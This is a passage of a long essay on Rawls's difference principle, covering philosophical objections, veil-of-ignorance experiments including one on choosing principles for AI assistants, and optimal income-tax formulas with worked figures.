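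Otsuka replies by comparing the complaints on each side. The mechanics would lose $50,000 under the first arrangement, while the mathematicians would lose only $35,000 under the second. But the mathematicians would be left with $40,000, less than the mechanics' $50,000 under the first, and would be $60,000 behind the other group, whereas the mechanics would be only $25,000 behind. He thinks these two facts together outweigh the mechanics' larger loss. He admits that a flatter curve could reverse the verdict, and concludes that the difference principle is not fundamental. It follows from a more basic requirement, to minimize the strongest complaint, only if the economy has a suitable shape.

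### Publicity and stability

Rawls also argued that citizens should know which principles govern their society, because those principles teach them how to regard one another. He expected trust to grow if everyone knew that large incomes were allowed only when they helped the people at the bottom. He added that citizens should be able to check whether their institutions follow the principles. Legislators who maximise average welfare must measure and add up everyone's welfare, which invites suspicion, whereas the difference principle uses income, wealth and other things that people can observe.

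The second part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Citizens can find out fairly easily whether anyone has fallen below a minimum, but to check whether the difference principle is met, they have to know whether some untried combination of taxes and wages would have given the worst-off more. Legislators who follow the guaranteed-minimum rule could also use average income instead of average welfare, which removes much of the measurement problem.

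A principle is stable, in Rawls's sense, if people who grow up under it come to support it for its own sake. He thought the best-off were the most likely to demand new terms, since they gain the most from moving past the peak of the curve and hold the positions that would let them make that move. By publicly accepting the difference principle, they assure everyone else that they won't try to. But the difference principle leaves them with more to gain by breaking their word. The best-off group would gain 57 units by moving from B to D, the system with the highest average, and only 31 by moving there from C.

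Rawls answered that the guaranteed-minimum rule places too great a burden on the worst-off, who have to accept less over their whole lives so that people who already have more can have more still. To do this willingly, they would need strong sympathy with the better-off, while the difference principle relies on the more common tendency to return benefits. That may be true, but it is a claim about psychology, and it is not obvious that people at the bottom of B would feel they had received a benefit and owed something in return.

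### The strains of commitment and self-respect

Because the parties' agreement is final, they have to be confident of keeping it wherever they end up. Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, quotes Rawls's statement that they "cannot enter into agreements that may have consequences they cannot accept". Rawls thought the strain of keeping the agreement could become too great in two ways. People may grow so resentful that they are ready to use violence, or they may withdraw from public life and come to see their society's principles as someone else's. He conceded that a decent minimum would prevent the first, but thought that preventing the second required a minimum based on reciprocity, because the worst-off would then know that other people's advantages benefit them.

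The argument from self-respect depends on the same prediction. Rawls feared that a welfare state with no limit on inequality above its minimum would produce a discouraged underclass that depended on benefits and took no part in politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him by citing the low political participation of the poorest people in existing welfare states.

We can't infer much about C from that evidence. The guaranteed-minimum rule also requires fair equality of opportunity and political liberties that are worth roughly as much to the poor as to the rich, and no existing welfare state comes close to providing both. The poorest citizens of existing welfare states may withdraw because their schools are bad or because donors have more influence than voters. Someone who had all those guarantees, and 12 units instead of 14, might not withdraw.

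Rawls needs the prediction to be right because the parties choose for their own advantage, not from a sense of fairness, and so have no reason to care about reciprocity for its own sake. They would care about it only if losing it threatened their self-respect or their ability to keep the agreement. If a decent minimum protects both, a party has only the two extra units at the bottom to weigh against the larger gains elsewhere.

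### Waldron's minimum

In his 1986 article *John Rawls and the Social Minimum*, Jeremy Waldron argued that Rawls's own premises lead to a minimum based on need. According to Pomona College's *Rawls and a social minimum*, Waldron held that people who fear they could not keep an agreement have good reason to insist that it meet their needs, but that Rawls had not shown why they must also insist on the largest possible minimum.

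Waldron's standard is an absolute one based on what people need, while the minimum under the difference principle depends on what the economy can deliver. Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?* draws the same contrast. The difference matters more as a society becomes richer. Suppose basic needs cost 12 units and every income in the earlier table triples, so that System D gives the groups 15, 90 and 255. The guaranteed-minimum rule selects D because it meets everyone's needs and has the highest average, even though the worst-off would have 42 under System B. In a rich enough society, a fixed minimum no longer limits the pursuit of the highest average.

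Waldron's defenders can reply that needs are partly social, so the minimum should rise as a society grows richer. A person may need a telephone to find work once employers assume that everyone has one. This is plausible, but then citizens have to decide how fast the minimum should rise, and the standard becomes less independent of what other people have.

Rawls accepted part of the criticism. In 1971 he had suggested that people who adjust a minimum until it seems fair may be using the difference principle without realising it. He withdrew that suggestion after Waldron described a different basis for the minimum. He also allowed that the two minimums might be much the same in practice.

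Rawls still thought the difference principle had the advantage of setting a definite standard. Under the guaranteed-minimum rule, citizens will go on disagreeing about what counts as decent, and the better-off will press for less. The difference principle sets the minimum at the highest level any feasible arrangement can sustain. Citizens then know what they are looking for but not the amount, because economists who disagree about how people respond to taxes will disagree about where that level is. A government can estimate the cost of food, housing and schooling with more confidence. Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, reports that critics also consider Rawls's own account of a satisfactory minimum imprecise.

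### A tenth of a unit

So far the worst-off have stood to lose 2 of their 14 units. A different system, F, gives the three groups 13.9, 60 and 200, for an average of 91.3, compared with 20 under B. The difference principle still selects B over F, even though moving to F would take less than one per cent of the worst-off group's income and the other groups together would gain 2,140 units for each unit lost.

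Most of Rawls's reasons for preferring B to C do little to support that choice here. It is hard to believe that people could keep their agreement or their self-respect with 14 units but not with 13.9. The size of the gap in C is more worrying, since the best-off group would have fourteen times as much as the worst-off group instead of twice as much, and might use its money to gain political power. But if the figures stand for shares of all the primary goods, including the social bases of self-respect, the 13.9 already reflects much of that harm. And a society that failed to protect equal political liberties would violate the guaranteed-minimum rule too.

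Reciprocity is the remaining reason, and F is a hard case for it. The worst-off can still complain that others gain at their expense. But on Otsuka's view, the strength of a complaint depends partly on the size of the loss, and the best-off group would lose 172 units if society chose B. Someone who weighs complaints this way could easily side with the best-off.

Rawls's proposal to tax gains past the peak is a more practical reply. If government moved 0.2 units from the best-off group to the worst-off, the result would be 14.1, 60 and 199.8, which is better than B for every group, and the difference principle would select it. The objection therefore applies only to a society where no tax or public service can move a tenth of a unit to the poor from people who have 200. Such a society is hard to imagine if the worst-off lose only income, but easier to imagine if they lose some authority at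 work, which money may not replace.

### Whether groups rise and fall together

Rawls also expected the fortunes of different groups to be connected in two ways. Under chain connection, any change that benefits both the top and bottom groups also benefits those in the middle. Under close-knitness, any change in one group's position changes every other group's position, for better or worse (Mandle 2014, *Chain connection*).

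Both conditions can hold for F. When a society moves from B to F, every group's position changes, as close-knitness requires. Chain connection does not apply to this move, because it concerns only changes that benefit the worst-off. To rule out F, Rawls must also claim that the curve falls steeply after its peak, or that taxes can recover the loss.

The two conditions also achieve less than Rawls hoped in other cases. He thought that where they held, applying the difference principle would benefit every group at each step. Hun Chung, a philosopher and political scientist at Waseda University, gives counterexamples in *Would Helping the Poor Benefit Everybody?*, published in The Journal of Politics. In one, the worst-off group's share rises, falls and then rises to a higher peak. A society might move from (10, 10, 10) to (12, 14, 16), then to (11, 13, 20), and then to (14, 18, 28). Both conditions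 hold throughout, but the worst-off lose at the second step.

In Chung's other example, the worst-off do equally well at two peaks of the curve, and the other groups do better at the second. The difference principle permits a society to stay at the first peak even though it could make two groups better off without making the third worse off. Rawls could use leximin, his second version of the principle, to select the better peak. Chung objects that leximin then treats almost identical cases in opposite ways. It would select F over B if F gave the worst-off exactly 14 units, but it would select B if F gave them 13.999, and the best-off group would lose 172 units to spare the worst-off a loss of 0.001.

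Mandle says that Rawls used both conditions to simplify the exposition, and that his defence of his principles does not depend on either. This limits the damage from Chung's examples, but it leaves the reply to F depending on a prediction about real economies, and one can doubt whether such a prediction can defend a moral principle.

Rawls thought it could, because he was proposing a public standard for a society that already meets his other requirements, and a counterexample from a society that could not exist under those requirements would be irrelevant. But he did not allow utilitarians the same defence when they predicted that slavery would never maximise welfare. This is partly excusable, because a mistaken prediction about slavery would deprive people of their freedom, while a mistaken prediction about F would cost the better-off some income.

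The prediction can justify using the difference principle as a working rule, but it cannot show that the smallest loss to the worst-off matters more than any gain to others. A society could adopt the principle with an exception for cases where the loss to everyone else is wildly out of proportion. If Rawls was right about economies, the exception would almost never apply. He would still have a fair reason to leave it out, because the better-off would argue over what counts as out of proportion whenever they wanted lower taxes. People who would choose F can accept this argument for a simple rule.

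### The prioritarian answer

Prioritarians can say directly that F is better, because the extra weight they give the worse-off is never absolute. A prioritarian who counted a unit sixteen times as much when it went to someone with half the income preferred B to C. To prefer B to F, she would have to count it about 2,500 times as much. She can therefore agree with Rawls when the worst-off would lose a serious amount, but not when they would lose almost nothing.

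*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* leaves room for this position. It finds Rawls's case for maximin unconvincing, but credits him with showing that the simple sum of welfare is only one of many things morality might require us to maximise. Prioritarians maximise a weighted sum, so they have to say where the weights come from. The difference principle needs no such weights, which is one reason Rawls thought citizens could apply it in public.

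Prioritarianism also has difficulty with large numbers of people. With the sixteenfold weight, it would be right to cut one person's income from 14 to 7 if this raised the incomes of 561 people from 28 to 29. Each of them would gain less than four per cent, while she would lose half her income. The difference principle would forbid this if she represented the worst-off group. Prioritarians can raise the weight, but at any finite weight, small gains to enough richer people will outweigh her loss.

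## What people choose when they do not know their place

Rawls and Harsanyi relied on reasoning alone and reached different conclusions about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Since the 1980s, researchers have run experiments in which volunteers choose a rule for dividing money before they learn which share will be theirs.

### Groups that had to agree

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, reported 98 sessions with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In 88 of them, groups of five students discussed four principles and tried to settle on one:

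- maximise the lowest income, which stood for Rawls's view
- maximise the average income, which stood for Harsanyi's view
- maximise the average once everyone has a set minimum, which is the guaranteed-minimum rule applied to income
- maximise the average while keeping the gap between the highest and lowest incomes below a set limit

The students first passed a test on the principles. In the basic version they also made practice choices for small sums, then talked for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously on a principle, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted it and randomly assigned each student to one of its five income classes. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

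Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 63 chose a guaranteed minimum, ten chose the highest average, seven chose a limit on the gap, and one chose the highest minimum. The seven groups that did not reach a decision were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut the discussions short. The total includes sessions in which students divided losses instead of gains, and others in which the instructions never mentioned justice.

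In the discussions, students said that nobody should go hungry, but they worried that a high minimum would discourage work. One student liked the idea of maximising the lowest income until they asked themselves, "Why would I want to work really hard and give them my money?" This objection rests partly on a misunderstanding of the difference principle, which rules out taxes so high that the poorest end up with less. Some students may therefore have voted against Rawls's principle because they mistook it for a demand for heavy taxation.

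The sums also made Rawls's principle unattractive. In a sample problem, the distribution with the highest minimum gave the poorest class $15,000 a year and the richest $21,000, while another gave them $14,000 and $31,000. The experimenters paid a dollar for every $10,000, so a student who picked the second distribution risked ten cents for the chance of an extra dollar. The choice resembles the one between systems B and F, where the difference principle is hardest to defend.

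A later American study used much the same procedure with 470 students and local residents aged 18 to 78. According to *The Deliberative Justice Project*, the researchers put them into 94 groups of five, varied the number of women in each group, and rolled a die to decide whether a group needed unanimity or only a majority. *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* reports the same people's preferences. Only 11 per cent ranked maximising the lowest income first, and 16 per cent preferred no redistribution. The guaranteed minimum had an average rank of 1.59 among the four options.

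People agreed much less about how high the minimum should be. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's North American groups set it at about $11,000 on average, and their Polish groups at nearly $20,000. In the later study it averaged $27,074 and ranged from nothing to $50,000. Among mixed-sex groups that had to decide unanimously, those with a liberal majority set it about $8,300 higher than the others. People behind the veil did not know their future income, but they still knew their own politics. The level matters because a high enough minimum is almost the same as the difference principle, while one near zero is almost the same as maximising the average.

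### Working under the chosen rule

A rule that looks fair in advance may look less fair to someone who has just paid tax under it. To test this, Frohlich and Oppenheimer had 28 groups of students do three rounds of paid work. Eighteen groups chose their own principle, and eleven of these chose a plain guaranteed minimum. The experimenters imposed a guaranteed minimum on the other ten without discussion. The students did not know in advance what the work would be, so they could not predict who would do well.

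The task was to correct spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Each of the first four corrections earned 25 cents, each of the next five $1.50, and each one after that $3. After every round, the experimenters taxed those above the minimum in proportion to their earnings and topped up those below it. The table shows the average number of corrections by taxpayers, who paid more than they received over the whole session, and by recipients, who received more than they paid.

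| Group | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their rule: taxpayers | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Chose their rule: recipients | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Had a rule imposed: taxpayers | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Had a rule imposed: recipients | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Recipients who had helped choose their rule raised their output by almost half, while those who had a rule imposed on them did not improve. Neither practice nor the rates of pay explain the difference, because both sets of recipients had the same practice at the task and a strong reason to reach five corrections. With a minimum of $11,000, a recipient gained nothing from a third or fourth correction, since four were worth only $8,320 a year on the experimenters' scale, but a fifth raised the figure to $20,800.

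These results suggest that people work harder under a rule they have accepted. In the groups that Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared, students who agreed with their rule made 6.9 corrections in the last round, compared with 5.0 for those who disagreed. But the experiment cannot rule out that redistribution reduces effort, because no group was assigned to work without it. It also compared a chosen rule with an imposed one, so it cannot show how much people would have produced under the difference principle.

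Support for the guaranteed minimum barely fell after the taxes, with 68 of 105 students ranking it first before the work began and 66 afterwards. Rawls had feared that such a rule would leave the worst-off feeling that society's principles were not their own. The recipients showed no sign of this, but they were the worst-off for only an afternoon, and their position affected nothing outside the laboratory.

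### When a low place is expensive

A defender of Rawls can object that these experiments left out the condition his argument most depends on, which is that some outcomes are hard to accept. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, tried to include that condition in an experiment on 201 students in Taiwan. Each student chose how to divide money between two people without knowing which of the two they would be. The most unequal division gave one person 240 units and the other nothing. Each step towards equality took 20 units from the better-placed person but gave only 10 to the other, until both had 80.

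The students then had two minutes to move sliders on a screen to their exact midpoints, earning 30 units for each one. In practice rounds, they completed 12.7 sliders on average when they could see a number showing the slider's position, and 5.6 when they could not. The number stood for a primary good. In one version of the experiment, everybody saw it. In the others, students saw it only if they had received a minimum amount from the division, either 35 or 75 units depending on the version.

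With no threshold, 14 per cent of students chose the equal division, compared with 54 per cent when the threshold was 75. Teng and colleagues interpret this as majority support for the difference principle once people stand to lose primary goods, but the payoffs suggest a different interpretation. The table shows what someone with an equal chance of either place could expect to earn in total, based on average scores from the practice rounds.

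| Division chosen | No threshold | Threshold of 35 | Threshold of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 and 0 | 501 | 395 | 395 |
| 160 and 40 | 481 | 481 | 375 |
| 80 and 80 | 461 | 461 | 461 |

The maximin criterion selects the equal division in every column. With a threshold of 75, that division also has the highest expected payoff, so a student who wanted the most money on average would choose it too. This is why the high stakes changed the result, and Harsanyi would have predicted the same majority as Rawls. Since both people get 80 under the equal division, choosing it also doesn't show whether a student favors the difference principle or strict equality.

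The version with a threshold of 35 is a better test because its highest expected payoff comes from giving 160 to one person and 40 to the other. In their statistical analysis, Teng and colleagues found that expected utility helped explain the choices in this version, while a special preference for the maximin division did not. They accept this result because they read Rawls as saying that people behind the veil would choose the difference principle to maximise their expected utility. But that reading removes the disagreement with Harsanyi that the experiments were supposed to settle.

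In further experiments with 128 students, participants divided leeway in a slider task, meaning how far a slider could be from its midpoint and still count. This leeway was useful but not essential. Thirty-five per cent chose the division that was best for the worse-placed person, against 21 per cent when only money was at stake, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share rose to 66 per cent among students who had just made a similar decision about money, and fell to 14 per cent when a single decision set both money and leeway. Teng and colleagues could not explain these changes.

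### Saving the greater number

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman obtained a result that appears to support Harsanyi. Their paper, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered a dilemma by asking what they would want if they did not know which of the people affected they would be. They then made a moral judgement or a choice in an ordinary version of the same dilemma. They were more willing than participants who had not done the exercise to sacrifice one person to save several, and to give money to the charity that would do more good with it.

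Choosing to save five people rather than one does not conflict with the preference for a guaranteed minimum. The worst outcome is death either way, so the maximin rule gives no reason to prefer either option. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a one in six chance of dying if the five are saved and a five in six chance if they are not, so even an extremely cautious person would save the five.

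Surveys that do not use a veil show the same willingness to save more people. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* asked members of the public about scarce intensive care for newborns, and also whether to send a lifeboat to five people or to one. The overwhelming majority chose the five, although some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin. The answers show that people consider the number of lives saved, but they do not measure how much of their own income people would give up for someone poorer.

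Studies of income find more support for giving priority to the worst-off, though the amount varies. Teng and colleagues cite one study in which 20 per cent of people who were not behind a veil chose the maximin distribution, and another in which 40 per cent did in some versions, about as many as chose the most efficient distribution. Kaisa Herne and Maria Suojanen found 60 per cent support for the difference principle among people who knew their places, but little behind the veil. Their participants had to agree unanimously or face a heavy penalty, so those who knew they were worst-placed could hold out for better terms, while people behind the veil could not.

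### The harvesting game

Google DeepMind ran its own experiments because people disagree about which values AI systems should follow, and developers need a fair way to choose principles for them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of a game about harvesting trees, with 2,508 participants in the United Kingdom.

Each participant joined a group of four with an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Each member had a separate field, and some fields had many more trees than others. Participants were promised a larger bonus for a larger harvest. They then chose whether to have the assistant collect as many trees as possible, which in practice helped the members with the densest fields, or collect trees for those who started out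 most disadvantaged. Some participants already knew which field they had, while others chose behind a veil and found out afterwards.

Weidinger and colleagues call the second instruction prioritarian, but it gives the worst-placed absolute priority, so it is closer to the maximin criterion. The table shows how the veil affected people's odds of choosing this instruction, and of keeping their original choice after moving to a field where the other instruction would pay them more. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If half the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-placed, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent did so behind the veil.

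| Study | People analysed | Version of the game | Odds ratio: helping the worst-placed | Odds ratio: keeping the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic game | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 776 | Basic game, larger sample | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 707 | Live game with a figure to steer | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 | No clear effect |
| 5 | 196 | Instructions labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear effect | No clear effect |

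The larger studies give more reliable estimates. In Study 1, the true ratio for helping the worst-placed could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. Even so, the veil made people more likely to help the worst-placed in four out of five studies, and a majority of those behind it did so.

Participants explained their choices in their own words, and coders recorded whether they mentioned fairness or equality. By one statistical measure, these mentions accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil in Study 1, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5 per cent for political views. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness, not by making them cautious.

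That conclusion is too strong. People gave their reasons after they had chosen, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair. The reason and the choice would then be correlated even if caution had produced the choice. Study 4 weakens the fairness explanation further, because people still helped the worst-placed when they knew there was nobody else in the game to treat fairly. In Study 5, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the others but were not clearly more likely to help the worst-placed.

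To test whether participants would stick to their choices, the researchers randomly assigned them to a new field and asked which instruction they would choose for another round. They focused on people whose first choice had benefited them but would now deprive them of the assistant's help. In Study 2, among people who had first chosen to help the worst-placed, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people who had first chosen the largest harvest, about three in ten kept their choice, whether or not they had chosen behind the veil.

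The difference does not necessarily mean that the veil made anyone more committed to fairness. Many people who knew they had a poor field probably chose to help the worst-placed because they gained from it, so they had no reason to repeat the choice once they had a good field. Nobody behind the veil could base the choice on which field they had. The extra round was also hypothetical, so keeping the choice cost nothing, whereas the students who corrected spelling mistakes had paid tax out of their own earnings.

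Participants also could not choose a guaranteed minimum, the option that had won easily in the earlier group experiments. Anyone who wanted to protect the worst-placed up to a point and then maximise the harvest had to choose one goal or the other. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing rules that combine the two. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said they had studied AI only in a harvesting game and would like to see the experiment repeated in other regions and cultures.

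### Caution or concern for others

People behind a veil of ignorance may protect the worst position out of concern for others or because they might end up in it themselves. To separate these motives, the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch compared people who chose a division for themselves and another person with people who faced the same gamble alone. According to Weidinger and colleagues, she found that people gave the worst position more weight when another person's income was also at stake. Teng and colleagues repeated the comparison, with 38 students facing the gamble alone, and found no clear difference.

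If concern for others has only a small effect, most of the disagreement between experiments could come from the options they offered. People given a compromise usually took it. When they had to choose between the extremes, the result depended on how much they would lose by getting a low place and on how the experimenters described the options. Participants in Study 5 saw bar charts of who would gain under each instruction, but the veil had no clear effect without a phrase about the disadvantaged. People also choose between descriptions in real politics, so the other results are not worthless, but a majority in one experiment is little evidence of what people would choose under a different description.

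### From choice to justice

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought their experiments could show what justice requires. They argued that people judge badly when their own interests are at stake, so what people agree on without knowing their interests has a claim to be fair. They thought a philosopher working alone could not predict how a varied group would balance its members' concerns. They also said that their conclusion would be undermined if the participants were too much alike, if their backgrounds explained their choices, or if the group decisions ignored what the members wanted.

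Passing these tests would show that the participants were impartial, but they could still be willing to gamble. Suppose volunteers accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a slave for a higher average income. Their agreement would show how they regard small risks, but the person who became a slave could still object. Otsuka's example of the healthy child and the disabled child raised this difficulty for the original position, and the same difficulty applies to an experiment in which anyone might occupy any place.

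The vote for a guaranteed minimum does not refute Rawls either. Unlike the parties in his original position, the students knew their own talents, religion and aims, and they were dividing only a few dollars. Even a perfect imitation of the original position would show only what people choose there. To conclude that the result is just, one must also believe that the original position is a fair way to decide, which is a moral claim that needs an argument.

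Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence cannot settle a moral question, but they give extra authority to preferences that people still hold after reflection. Stability alone cannot justify that authority, since an aristocrat may reflect on his privileges at length and remain entirely satisfied with them. A stable choice would deserve more weight if people kept it even when they lost something by it, as the taxpayers in the production rounds did.

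Appealing to moral intuition instead does not avoid the problem. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that the cognitive biases that affect people's choices behind the veil also affect the intuitions by which they judge moral theories. On this view, the best anyone can do is revise theories and intuitions in light of each other until they agree. Experimental results can help, for instance when they show that people who say they favour the worst-off change their minds if the wording changes.

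Experiments can more directly test Rawls's arguments from stability and the strains of commitment, because these rely on predictions about behaviour. A longer version of the spelling experiment could have some groups work under the difference principle and others under the guaranteed minimum for months, with enough money at stake to matter. If recipients were as cooperative under the guaranteed minimum, Rawls would lose one of his main reasons for asking the better-off to give up more.

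## How incentives limit what the worst-off can receive

The students who feared that Rawls's principle would discourage work were right that incentives limit what the worst-off can receive, since a government can only share out what people produce. Under the difference principle, the government should stop raising taxes at the point where a higher rate would leave less for the worst-off. In the simplest case, that point depends only on the elasticity of earnings, which is the percentage change in earnings when the share a person keeps after tax rises by one per cent.

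Francis Edgeworth showed in 1897 that if people earned the same whatever the tax, a utilitarian would tax away all earnings and divide the proceeds equally, because an extra unit of income does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The maximin criterion would give the same result. As far as Arrow could see, only incentives prevent it from requiring a 100 per cent tax on income above some level.

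### A government that sees earnings but not ability

*An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (Mirrlees 1971) gave the problem its modern form. In its model, everyone has the same tastes, but some people produce more per hour than others. Someone who produces *n* units an hour and works *y* hours earns *ny*. The government sees only these earnings, so it cannot tell a skilled person who works twenty hours from a labourer who earns the same in sixty. It would like to tax ability but can tax only earnings, so an able person can avoid part of the tax by working less.

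Mirrlees thought income was the most reliable sign of earning power, though he also mentioned IQ, degrees, address and age. But an income tax that brought about full equality would "completely discourage unpleasant work". Arrow pointed out that a tax on ability would avoid this problem if people reported their ability honestly.

The government in the model decides how much people at each level of earnings may keep, knowing that they will then decide how much to work. Mirrlees left out saving, emigration and differences in taste. He also assumed that people choose their hours by rational calculation. He thought this might be seriously unrealistic for high earners, since some of them seem to work for reasons that have little to do with pay. To the extent that he was right, taxing high earners reduces output less than the model implies.

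In Mirrlees's model, the government maximises a total based on everyone's welfare. In separate 1973 papers, Anthony Atkinson and Edmund Phelps replaced this total with the welfare of the worst-off person. They found that even a government concerned only with that person should stop short of equalising incomes, because beyond some point higher taxes would reduce what it could give the worst-off. Rawls mentioned economists' interest in the maximin criterion when he defended it the following year. His theory ranks people by primary goods, while Atkinson and Phelps ranked them by welfare, which also depends on how hard they work. The two rankings agree if the worst-off do not work and have only what the government gives them.

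### The largest grant

Suppose the government taxes all earnings at a single rate *t* and divides the revenue equally among everyone. Piketty and Saez (2012), in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation*, consider this a reasonable first approximation of real systems, because schools, health care, pensions and benefits taken together are worth roughly the same to people at different incomes. Suppose also that the worst-off earn nothing, and that average earnings are

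*Z* = 100(1 − *t*)^*e*

where *e* is the elasticity. Average earnings are 100 without a tax and fall as the tax rises. The grant that each person receives is

*G* = *tZ* = 100*t*(1 − *t*)^*e*

and its slope is

d*G*/d*t* = 100(1 − *t*)^(*e*−1) × [1 − (1 + *e*)*t*]

The part before the square brackets is positive at any rate below 100 per cent. The grant therefore grows as long as (1 + *e*)*t* is less than 1 and shrinks after that, so it is largest at

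*t* = 1/(1 + *e*)

With an elasticity of 0.5, the best tax rate for the worst-off is two-thirds. The last column of the table shows the after-tax income, including the grant, of someone who earns twice the average.

| Tax rate | Average earnings | Grant to the worst-off | Income of the high earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 25% | 86.6 | 21.7 | 151.6 |
| 50% | 70.7 | 35.4 | 106.1 |
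| 66.7% | 57.7 | 38.5 | 77.0 |
| 90% | 31.6 | 28.5 | 34.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the tax rate from 50 to 51 per cent increases it by a fiftieth and cuts the share of earnings people keep by a fiftieth, from 50 to 49 per cent. Earnings fall by half that proportion, or about 1 per cent, so revenue still grows. Raising the rate from 90 to 91 per cent increases it by only about 1 per cent but cuts the share people keep by a tenth, from 10 to 9 per cent. Earnings then fall by about 5 per cent, so revenue falls.

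Incomes are much closer together at a tax rate of 90 per cent than at two-thirds, but the worst-off have 10 units less. These figures lie on Rawls's curve of feasible shares. On the rising part of the curve, from a tax rate of 100 per cent down to two-thirds, every cut benefits both the high earner and the person with no earnings. At the peak, where the rate is two-thirds, the high earner has exactly twice as much as the worst-off.

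The same formula holds if some people respond to taxes by stopping work or spending less time in education, as long as *e* includes those responses. Piketty and Saez show that it also holds if earnings depend partly on luck. The rate rises as the elasticity falls. It is 80 per cent if *e* is 0.25 and 100 per cent if people do not respond to taxes.

Part of the response may come from people moving income into forms that the government taxes lightly, and better tax law can reduce that part. If avoidance accounts for half of an elasticity of 0.5, closing the loopholes would raise the best rate from 67 to 80 per cent. The difference principle requires the best feasible design of the economy, so a government cannot justify low taxes by pointing to loopholes it could close. Some avoidance would remain, because cash businesses and foreign accounts are expensive or impossible to monitor.

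A government could also raise more if people did not notice all of the tax. According to the formula in *Tax Salience* (2026), revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(*s*(1 + *e*)) when people respond to only a fraction *s* of the rate. If *e* is 0.5, lowering *s* from 1 to 0.9 raises the peak rate from 67 to 74 per cent. But relying on this would be hard to reconcile with Rawls's view that citizens should be able to check how their institutions work.

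### Why a utilitarian would choose a lower rate

In the example above, a tax of 60 per cent gives the worst-off 37.9 units and leaves the high earner with 88.5. Raising the tax to two-thirds gives the worst-off about half a unit more, while the high earner loses 11.6 units and gains some leisure. The maximin criterion requires the increase. A utilitarian would probably reject it because she also counts the high earner's loss.

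Piketty and Saez express the difference with a more general formula:

*t* = (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *e*)

Here *g* is the value society places on a dollar distributed in proportion to earnings, divided by the value it places on a dollar shared equally. Under the maximin criterion, *g* is zero in the simplest case, where the worst-off have no earnings and so get nothing from a dollar distributed in proportion to earnings. A utilitarian places some value on benefits to earners, so her *g* is higher and her tax rate lower. If society values the two dollars equally, *g* is 1 and there is no reason to redistribute.

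The table shows the tax rates Piketty and Saez calculated from American earnings in 2010. For the utilitarian case, they assumed that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The last column gives the rate that the median earner, who earns 70 per cent of the average, would choose out of self-interest.

| Elasticity | Maximin | Utilitarian | Median earner |
|---|---|---|---|
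| 0.25 | 80% | 61% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 67% | about 50% | 38% |

When they wrote, taxes in most rich countries took between 35 and 50 per cent of national income, well below either maximin rate. A majority of self-interested voters would not choose the maximin rate in either case.

The worst-off lose less from the utilitarian's choice than the gap between the tax rates suggests. In the simple example, a tax of 50 per cent instead of two-thirds lowers their income by 8 per cent and raises average earnings by 22 per cent. Someone who thought the difference principle too demanding can cite this as a realistic case. Rawls's reply is to tax the gains of the better-off further. This fails if only a flat tax is available, because at two-thirds it already raises as much as it can. He would need a tax whose rate varies with income.

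### The rate on the highest incomes

Now suppose the government can charge a separate rate *τ* on income above a high threshold *z**. Let *z*ₘ be the average income of the people above it. The government considers raising *τ* by a small amount Δ:

- If earnings do not change, each of these people pays Δ(*z*ₘ − *z**) more on average.
- The share they keep of each extra dollar falls by the proportion Δ/(1 − *τ*). Their average earnings therefore fall by *ez*ₘΔ/(1 − *τ*), and the government loses *τ* times this amount.

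A government that values top earners' income only for the tax it yields should raise the rate until the gain equals the loss:

*z*ₘ − *z** = *ez*ₘ*τ*/(1 − *τ*)

The result is simpler with the ratio

*a* = *z*ₘ/(*z*ₘ − *z**)

which measures how thin the top tail of incomes is. If most people above the threshold are only just above it, *a* is high, and a higher rate discourages them while bringing in little money. If many earn several times the threshold, *a* is low and the tax raises much more. Dividing both sides of the condition by *z*ₘ gives 1/*a* = *eτ*/(1 − *τ*), and therefore

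*τ* = 1/(1 + *ae*)

The flat tax is the special case in which the threshold is zero and *a* is 1.

Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, applied the formula to the top 1 per cent of American taxpayers. The threshold for this group was about $400,000 and its average income about $1.2 million, so *a* was 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. With their middling estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity, the best top rate is 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.25), or 73 per cent. The actual top rate at the time, including state and sales taxes, was about 42.5 per cent, which would have been best only if the elasticity were about 0.9. If the group's average income had been $600,000 and the elasticity still 0.25, *a* would have been 3 and the best rate 57 per cent.

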